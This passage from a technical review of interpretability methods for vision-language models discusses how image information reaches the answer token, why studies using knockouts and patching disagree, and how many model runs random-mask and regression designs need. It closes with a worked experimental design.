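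A third path may run through the template tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, which Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked. These tokens can attend to the image and pass information from it to the final token, so the apparently direct route may run partly through them. They may also explain why blocking the final token's attention to the question lowered the score on relations by only 1.5 points, while blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowered it by 34.9.

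### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies of LLaVA models reached different conclusions using knockouts. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 photographs. When they blocked the final token's attention to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours at every layer, the model kept 67% of its correct answers. They concluded that the final token reads some object information directly.

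Zhang and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B, image information reaches the final token mostly through the question tokens. When they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image in the early layers, the probability of the right answer fell by about 60% on average. Blocking the final token from attending to the image had little effect, apart from a slight one on open questions about attributes.

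Salazar and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in the tasks. Their results support this, because listing the possible answers in the prompt made Qwen3-VL-4B rely more on the question tokens when naming objects, while just rewording the question didn't. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the options, as in "wood or metal?", and a fourth asks for yes or no. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object without giving options.

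The knockouts also differed in size. Zhang and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in a model with 40, so the final token could still attend to the image in the other 31. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, blocking any one range of about ten layers preserved at least 82% of the right answers, compared with 67% when they blocked all layers. A small effect in each range is therefore weak evidence against a direct route. Neo and colleagues didn't test whether the question tokens needed to attend to the image. Both sets of results could come from one model in which the two routes carry overlapping information, whether one route is a fallback for the other or their contributions add.

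Salazar and colleagues used Neo and colleagues' questions, yet blocking the final token from the whole image did no harm in Qwen3-VL-4B, so differences in task don't fully explain why the results differ. The two studies also used different models and scoring. Salazar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right object scored highest among 22 candidates, which is easier than producing the right word from the whole vocabulary.

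### Changing the prompt on one image

An experimenter can avoid both noise and competing images by keeping the image fixed and changing the question. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was and, in a separate prompt, what colour strawberries usually are. They kept the cases where the model answered "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second, which left 73 to 212 images for each of five models. They then patched the final token's states from one run into the other.

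The researchers patched individual attention heads and found a small group that helped to switch between the two answers. When they set the outputs of these heads to zero, 68% to 96% of the answers based on knowledge changed, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the picture did. They conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge.

The image is intact in every run, so a missing image can't have activated a fallback. But the choice of contrast still matters, as it does with image pairs, because the comparison won't detect heads that read the colour the same way under both prompts.

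As a check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and patched between images with the original and changed colours. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, switching off the heads they found this way changed 40.6% of the picture-based answers and only 1.4% of the knowledge-based ones. The asymmetry also reversed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT, but not in the two PaliGemma models. The researchers emphasise that even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment. Still, the reversal suggests that part of the original asymmetry came from comparing prompts. They propose a future experiment that combines both prompts with both images to separate the effect of the conflict from those of the prompt and the image.

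Patching between prompts can't distinguish the direct route from the text-mediated one in this design, because the researchers patched the final token, which has already received information from both routes. Patching the image tokens wouldn't help in a model like LLaVA, because the states of those tokens don't depend on the question.

*Believing Is Seeing* tested whether a conflict with prior knowledge changes the route. In eleven models, it patched between an image and an edited copy. Evidence about the object moved from the image tokens to the answer position at 53% to 74% of the model's depth, and it followed the same route when the image agreed with the model's expectations. An image that contradicts prior knowledge therefore doesn't seem to require a special route. This doesn't establish what happens when image tokens and question tokens disagree, since that conflict exists only because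 the experimenter created it.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers also disagree about whether damaged language models activate backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models compensated for the loss of individual heads across a wide range of text, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

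Salazar and colleagues see their result as a stronger version of this, because Qwen3-VL-4B keeps almost all its accuracy after a knockout. But accuracy doesn't measure how strongly the model favors the right answer. If the logit difference falls from 8 to 2, the model still answers correctly, even though it has lost three quarters of the evidence for that answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair does not require a backup that switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half the total effect on the answer. They then gradually changed these neurons' activations from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches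 on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then respond sharply.

Most of these components worked against the main neurons even in the undamaged model. Weakening the main neurons also weakened this opposition, so the model lost less than expected and seemed to have repaired itself. This result shows that an experiment with only an intact run and a fully damaged one can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, and their result doesn't show that VLM routes behave the same way.

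### Experiments that could decide

The simplest test is to repeat the experiment with pairs and report logit differences. In the example above, replacing the banana's question tokens with the kite's would lower the logit difference from 8 to 4 if the routes' effects add. If the question tokens are an unused fallback, the difference should stay at 8. The answer is "banana" either way, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

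Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe a more general test with four runs. Let $Y_{11}$ be the logit difference with clean image and question tokens, $Y_{10}$ with only the image tokens clean, $Y_{01}$ with only the question tokens clean, and $Y_{00}$ with neither. As for two masked regions, the interaction is

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

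If the routes' effects add, the values could be 8, 6, 2 and 0, giving an interaction of 0. If the question tokens matter only when the image is missing, the values could be 8, 8, 2 and 0, giving an interaction of −2. The interaction can be large. For one attention head that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, restoring the head in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29.

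The runs that patch both parts are important for detecting interactions between them. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared how well different patching designs detect interactions between attention heads. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean-square difference between two hypotheses about an interaction was over ten times larger when both sites changed than when only one did.

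Even a negative interaction doesn't prove that one route is a backup for the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for four heads that earlier researchers had called backups. But three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, so they weren't compensating for those heads in particular. In a VLM, a negative interaction could arise because the final layers respond less to additional evidence when they already have a lot.

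An experimenter could distinguish a switch from a gradual response by fading the image tokens from clean to corrupted, as in Piórczyński and colleagues' interpolation test, and swapping the question tokens between the banana and the kite at each step to measure the change in the logit difference. If the routes' effects add, the change will be the same at every step. If the question tokens are a fallback that switches on, the change will stay near zero until the image signal is almost gone. A steady increase would suggest a gradual interaction like the ones Ahmad and colleagues found.

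The corrupted image also needs a control, because noise both removes the competing object and makes the input unusual. A photograph of a person whose hands are out of the frame would lack the object but still be an ordinary image. If the question tokens recover "banana" with this photograph as well as with noise, the unusual input is not the reason the model relies on them.

Finally, blocking both routes at once would show how much image information passes through the template tokens. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) controls attention to the image from question positions and answer positions separately, so this test could use a similar setup. If accuracy stayed high when only the template tokens could read the image, neither the direct nor the text-mediated route would explain the model's answers.

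## How many model runs each design needs

Tracing one image pair takes few model runs. In a VLM with 28 layers, an experimenter who restores the same tokens one layer at a time needs one clean run, one corrupted run and 28 patched runs, or 30 in total. Random masks require far more runs, because the experimenter must average over many masks to estimate the effect of a region. The number depends on the precision the experimenter wants and on how they analyse the results.

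### The cost of random masks

If each region is visible in half of $N$ masks, the estimate of its main effect is the difference between two averages, each over $N/2$ runs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logit difference over masks. Each average has a variance of about $s^2/(N/2)$, so the standard error of the main effect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{N} + \frac{2s^2}{N}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

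With $s = 2$ logits and a target error of 0.1, $N = (2 \times 2 / 0.1)^2 = 1{,}600$ masks. Halving the error to 0.05 would take 6,400 masks. The experimenter doesn't know $s$ in advance, but a pilot with 100 masks should estimate $s$ to within about 7%.

The number of regions doesn't appear in the formula, because every run contributes to the estimate for every region. The error does depend on how much of the image is visible. If each region is visible with probability $p$, the error is about $s/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. For the same $s$, masks that show 90% of the image therefore need 2.8 times as many runs as masks that show 50% to reach the same error. But $s$ is usually smaller when less is hidden.

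Restoring each of 28 layers separately under every mask takes 28 × 1,600 = 44,800 patched runs. With the 1,600 corrupted runs and one clean run, the total is 46,401. At ten runs a second, this would take about 77 minutes for one question about one photograph, and more than five days for 100 photographs.

Much of this computation is repeated. If the experimenter patches the output of layer 20, the first 20 layers compute exactly what they did in the corrupted run, so the patched run can start at layer 21 from saved states. Over all 28 layers, this cuts the language model's computation in the patched runs by about half. The vision encoder also has to process each masked image only once. When recovery jumps from almost nothing to almost everything, as it did at the handoff layer in SSU-Bench, a binary search can find the jump with five patched runs instead of 28, but it could miss a layer where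 recovery rises and then falls again.

Using the same masks for the corrupted and patched runs also reduces the number of runs needed. The experimenter is estimating how much the patch changes a region's effect, and the precision of that estimate depends on the spread of the difference between the two outputs. If both outputs have a spread of 2 logits and correlate at 0.9 across masks, the difference has a spread of only 0.89, and 320 masks are enough for an error of 0.1. With separate masks, the experimenter would need 3,200 masks for each kind of run.

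### Hiding one region at a time

Instead of using random masks, the experimenter can hide each region once and leave the rest of the image visible. If an image with 24 × 24 visual tokens is divided into 36 square regions of 4 × 4 tokens, this takes 37 runs, including the clean one. Patching each of 28 layers for each hidden region brings the total to 1,045 runs, about 1/44 as many as 1,600 random masks would need.

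These 37 results have no sampling error, because a network with fixed weights always gives the same logits for the same image. But each result applies only when everything else in the image is visible. If the flank and the head can substitute for each other, hiding only one may change little, so both look irrelevant. Random masks, which sometimes hide both, would reveal their effect. Averaging over half-hidden pictures is unnecessary, though, if the question is what an intact photograph loses without its flank.

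In an intermediate design for studying only the flank, the experimenter draws random masks for the rest of the image and runs each one twice, once with the flank visible and once with it hidden. The other regions are the same in both runs, so their own effects cancel. If the flank's effect varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.5, 25 pairs, or 50 runs, give a standard error of 0.1. Repeating this for all 36 regions would take 1,800 runs.

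### Why random designs suit people better than networks

Psychophysicists varied all regions of a picture at once because a person's responses to the same picture differ from trial to trial. A single comparison between the whole picture and the picture without the flank is therefore mostly noise. The experimenter has to repeat it, and trials that hide only the flank give no information about the grass. In a random design, every trial gives information about every region, so internal noise averages out over the whole experiment.

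Suppose a person rates how brown the cow looks on a scale comparable to logits, with internal noise of 2 on each trial, and the effects of the picture's 36 regions add. If the experimenter hides one region at a time, the most efficient plan is to show the whole picture six times as often as each version with a region hidden. Estimating each region's effect with an error of 0.1 then takes 19,600 trials. With random masks, it takes about 1,640 if the analysis accounts for the effects of the other regions. For a network with no internal noise whose regions' effects also add, 37 runs are enough with either design.

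| Observer | One region at a time | Random masks with regression |
|---|---|---|
| Person, additive effects | 19,600 | about 1,640 |
| Network, additive effects | 37 | 37 |
| Network, additive effects plus interactions | 37 (one context) | about 440 (average over contexts) |

The last figure assumes that interactions account for a quarter of the variance in the network's output. So for a network, random masks don't require fewer runs than single occlusions. The extra runs are worthwhile only if the experimenter wants to average over contexts or measure interactions.

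### What regression removes

With a deterministic network, all the error in a difference of averages comes from the choice of masks. In a sample of 100 masks, the cow might be visible in 50, and the grass might be visible in 28 of those 50 and 22 of the other 50. The grass is then visible 12 percentage points more often when the cow is visible. If showing the grass lowers the logit difference by 1, the estimate for the cow is 0.12 too low.

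Linear regression corrects for this imbalance by estimating all the regions together. If $z_i$ is 1 when region $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the output can be written as

$$f(z) = a + \sum_i \Delta_i \left(z_i - \tfrac12\right) + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\left(z_i - \tfrac12\right)\left(z_j - \tfrac12\right) + \dots,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the main effect of region $i$, $I_{ij}$ is the interaction between two regions, and the dots stand for interactions between three or more. With half-visible masks, these terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output splits into separate parts:

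$$s^2 = \frac14 \sum_i \Delta_i^2 + \frac1{16}\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}^2 + \dots$$

Regression on the $z_i$ removes the main effects from the error but leaves the interactions. If $s^2$ is 4 and the main effects account for 3 of it, the remaining spread is 1 logit instead of 2. The experimenter then needs 400 masks plus about one for each coefficient in the regression, or roughly 440. If there were no interactions, regression would give the exact effects from any 37 masks that differ enough to separate the regions.

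Running each mask together with its complement, which shows exactly what the first mask hid, can further reduce the number of runs needed. Pairwise interactions have the same value in both runs, since $z_i - \tfrac12$ and $z_j - \tfrac12$ both change sign, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one output from the other. If pairwise interactions account for 0.8 of the remaining variance of 1, about 230 runs are enough. If interactions among three regions account for all of it, pairing the masks nearly doubles the number of runs needed.

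Measuring the interaction between two regions takes about four times as many masks as measuring a main effect with the same precision. The interaction estimate compares four groups of $N/4$ masks, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect for the same $N$. With 36 regions, there are 630 pairs.

### Choices and logits

People usually answer with a choice, and many of the statistical tools in psychophysics exist to get the most out of choices. According to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Knoblauch and Maloney (2008) made a major advance by treating the classification image as a generalized linear model (GLM). For a masked picture, the model is

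$$P(\text{"brown"}) = F\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Big),$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. The experimenter looks for the weights $\beta_i$ that make the observed answers most probable. Unlike averaging noise fields, this doesn't require Gaussian noise, so it also works with masks.

If $F$ is logistic, the sum inside it is the log-odds of "brown". For a question with two answers, this equals the logit difference, so an experimenter who can read a VLM's logits can fit the same weights by ordinary regression. If the effects add and the log-odds have a mean of 0 and a spread of 2, the regression needs 37 runs, whereas sampled answers would need roughly 2,600 for an error of 0.1. The GLM is still the right tool for a closed model that returns only text.

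### Smooth and sparse maps

Fine maps need more model runs than coarse ones. If the experimenter splits each of the 36 regions into its 16 tokens and masks every token independently, a typical token has a sixteenth of its region's effect, but the spread of the output falls only to a quarter of its previous value. The experimenter therefore needs 16 times as many masks to get the same error relative to the size of the effects. Coarse regions are also better at hiding an object, since masking tokens independently almost never covers a whole cow.

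When a fine map is necessary, assumptions about its shape can replace some of the data. The auditory study asked three listeners, two of them co-authors, whether they heard "aba" or "ada" in noise. Each gave 10,000 responses in about three hours of testing, spread over up to a week. The GLM had 1,382 coefficients, most of them for small blocks of time and frequency. The researchers expected a direct fit to be too noisy to read, so they added a smoothness prior, a penalty on differences between neighbouring values in the map.

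*A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* writes this penalty as $\beta^\top L \beta$, where the matrix $L$ records which points are neighbours. With the usual choice of $L$, it is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring weights. The fit then maximises

$$\log P(\text{answers} \mid \beta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \beta^\top L \beta.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother map. According to the paper, a map fitted without the penalty would match its own trials closely but fail to predict responses to new stimuli. A natural choice is therefore the $\lambda$ whose map best predicts new responses. The penalty also blurs any sharp boundary that the observer really uses, so the map can be misleading.

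With a sparse prior, the experimenter assumes instead that a few features explain most of the map. Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2021), in *A Compressive Sensing Approach to Inferring Cognitive Representations with Reverse Correlation*, report that Mineault and colleagues (2009) needed about 80% fewer trials for a map of the same quality with such a prior. Roop and colleagues propose compressive sensing, which recovers a sparse signal from few measurements. They simulated an observer looking for the letter S in random patterns, and their method produced as good a map from 1,000 responses as the conventional method did from 10,000.

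That 90% reduction would probably be smaller with real observers, because the simulated observer used one fixed template, exactly as the method assumes. Roop and colleagues also tested the method on a study of faces, but they lacked the original data. They instead generated responses from the study's published maps, tried 1,000 sets of random stimuli for each map, and kept the set that reproduced it best. The clearer faces that resulted are therefore not independent evidence. A sparse prior also has much less room to improve a VLM map made from 36 coarse regions and continuous outputs than a map of thousands of pixels made from yes-or-no answers.

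Structured noise can also reduce the number of runs. When Borji and Lin tested a digit-recognising network with white noise, the averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 images. About 100 images were enough when they generated the noise with a briefly trained autoencoder, which gave it faint digit-like structure. As with their other structured noise, some of the resemblance will come from the noise itself.

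A better estimator can also change whether two kinds of stimulus appear to give different maps. *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* compared a GLM with a sparse prior to a form of reverse correlation on 169 auditory neurons. The GLM predicted responses to new sounds better, and its maps from birdsong and from noise differed significantly less from each other. Some of the apparent disagreement between stimuli had therefore come from the method of analysis, and the same could happen when comparing maps made with blur and with noise in a VLM.

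### Chance peaks and internal noise

In a map of 576 tokens, about 29 will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each token's effect must then be at least 3.9 standard errors from zero, or 3.2 if the map has only 36 regions. With a standard error of 0.1 logits, a region's effect must be at least about 0.32 logits to pass.

This correction is too strict for smooth maps, because neighbouring values rise and fall together and so amount to fewer independent tests. *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images* (Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues, 2005) uses random field theory to calculate the probability that a smooth random map has a peak above a given height. For a VLM, a permutation test is simpler and needs no additional model runs. The experimenter shuffles the outputs among the masks, recomputes the map and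 records its highest peak. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold for the real map is the height that only 5% of these peaks exceed.

Psychophysicists also show some stimuli twice to measure internal noise. If the noise inside the observer has the same variance as the observer's response to the noise in the stimulus, the two passes correlate at 0.5. An unbiased observer then gives the same yes-or-no answer both times on

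$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin(0.5)}{\pi} = \frac23$$

of the trials. This limits how well any template can predict the answers. If a template performs worse than the limit allows, the observer must be doing something that the template leaves out.

A deterministic network gives identical results on both passes, so the limit is perfect prediction. Any failure to predict its logits comes from interactions or estimation error, not noise. Repeating about 20 runs is still a useful check on the code, because randomly sampled answers, unfixed random seeds or small numerical differences between batches can make a supposedly deterministic experiment vary.

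### Are gradients cheaper?

All this sampling may not be necessary for anyone with access to the model's weights. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every pixel and every internal state. Multiplying each state's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted values approximates the effect of patching it. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 1,600 masks take the equivalent of about 4,800 runs instead of 46,401. The result covers every token and attention head as well as every layer.

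When the noise is weak, averaging the gradients directly is more efficient than computing a classification image, which by Stein's lemma is an estimate of the average gradient. For a purely linear model, one gradient gives the exact template, while regression on the pixel brightness of a 336 × 336 image would need 112,897 runs.

Gradients are less reliable for large changes, such as hiding a cow. If either of two regions is enough to produce the output, both gradients can be close to zero at the intact photograph. Averaging the gradient over several steps between the masked and intact images reduces this problem but needs more passes.

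There are also many ways to turn gradients into a map. Muzellec and colleagues compared attribution maps, which score each pixel's importance for a decision. They found that maps made by different methods on the same network differed far more than maps made by the same method on separately trained networks. Their 12 methods included some that remove information instead of using gradients, so the problem isn't specific to gradients. But a masking result still has a plain meaning, because it is the effect of replacing a particular region with a particular filling.

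A sensible compromise is to use gradients to choose layers and tokens, then patch the most promising ones. Because gradients can miss important sites, the experimenter should also patch some that scored low. If the gradient estimates correlate well with the actual patching effects over 100 masks, gradients can replace most of the remaining patching.

### A worked design

No published study seems to have regressed the effect of patching each layer of a VLM on random image masks, so this design is an illustration. The model has 28 layers and 576 visual tokens, and the aim is to find the layer by which the question tokens have received information about the cow's colour from each part of the photograph.

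The experimenter divides each of 100 photographs into the 36 regions and draws 100 random masks and their complements, 200 in all. The hidden regions are mid-grey. For each mask $k$ and layer $l$, the experimenter restores the clean states of the question tokens and records the gain $y_{kl}$, which is the patched logit difference between "brown" and "black" minus the corrupted one. Recovery would be a poor measure here because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, which is almost zero for masks that leave the cow visible.

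For each layer, the experimenter then fits

$$y_{kl} = a_l + \sum_i b_{li}\, h_{ki} + e_{kl},$$

where $h_{ki}$ is 1 if mask $k$ hides region $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $b_{li}$ is the additional gain from restoring layer $l$ when region $i$ is hidden. If hiding the flank lowers the corrupted logit difference by 1.5 on average and its coefficient is 0.3 at layer 12 and 1.2 at layer 18, restoring the question tokens repairs 20% of the damage at layer 12 and 80% at layer 18. These percentages are ratios of averages, so they are much more stable than the recovery from a single mask. They still show only that the restored states are sufficient, and the model may normally use the direct route.

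This design takes 1 + 200 + 5,600 = 5,801 runs per photograph and 580,100 for all 100 photographs, or about 16 hours at ten runs a second. Using 1,600 masks per photograph would take eight times as long and barely reduce the error of the average over photographs. With the variances assumed earlier, 200 masks give an error of about 0.11 for each region. If the effect of the cow's flank varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.8, its average over 100 photographs has an error of about 0.08 with either number of masks, so the experimenter needs more photographs to reduce it.

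To check the regression, the experimenter fits it on 80% of the mask pairs and predicts the gains for the rest, keeping each mask and its complement in the same group. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted gain and $\bar{y}$ is the average one. An $R^2$ of 0.75 would mean that separate effects of the regions explain three quarters of the variation in new masks. If the score is much lower, the experimenter can add interactions between the regions with the largest effects and see whether the predictions improve. A second test set, with only 10% of each photograph hidden, would show whether the coefficients also hold for nearly intact images.

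High $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that the regions with the largest coefficients matter more than others, so the design also needs a random control. In each photograph, the experimenter hides the four regions with the largest coefficients at layer 18 and measures the gain from restoring that layer, then repeats this with 100 random sets of four regions. The random regions should be at similar distances from the centre, since photographers usually place the subject near the middle. The 101 sets take 202 runs per photograph. The four chosen regions should produce a larger gain than nearly all the random sets. A similar control for the patch restores an equal number of randomly chosen tokens instead of the question tokens.

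The experimenter can then repeat the design with blurred regions in place of grey ones, which doubles the number of model runs. To check whether the filling changes which regions and layers appear to matter, the experimenter correlates the two sets of coefficients, using the split-half correction for sampling error.
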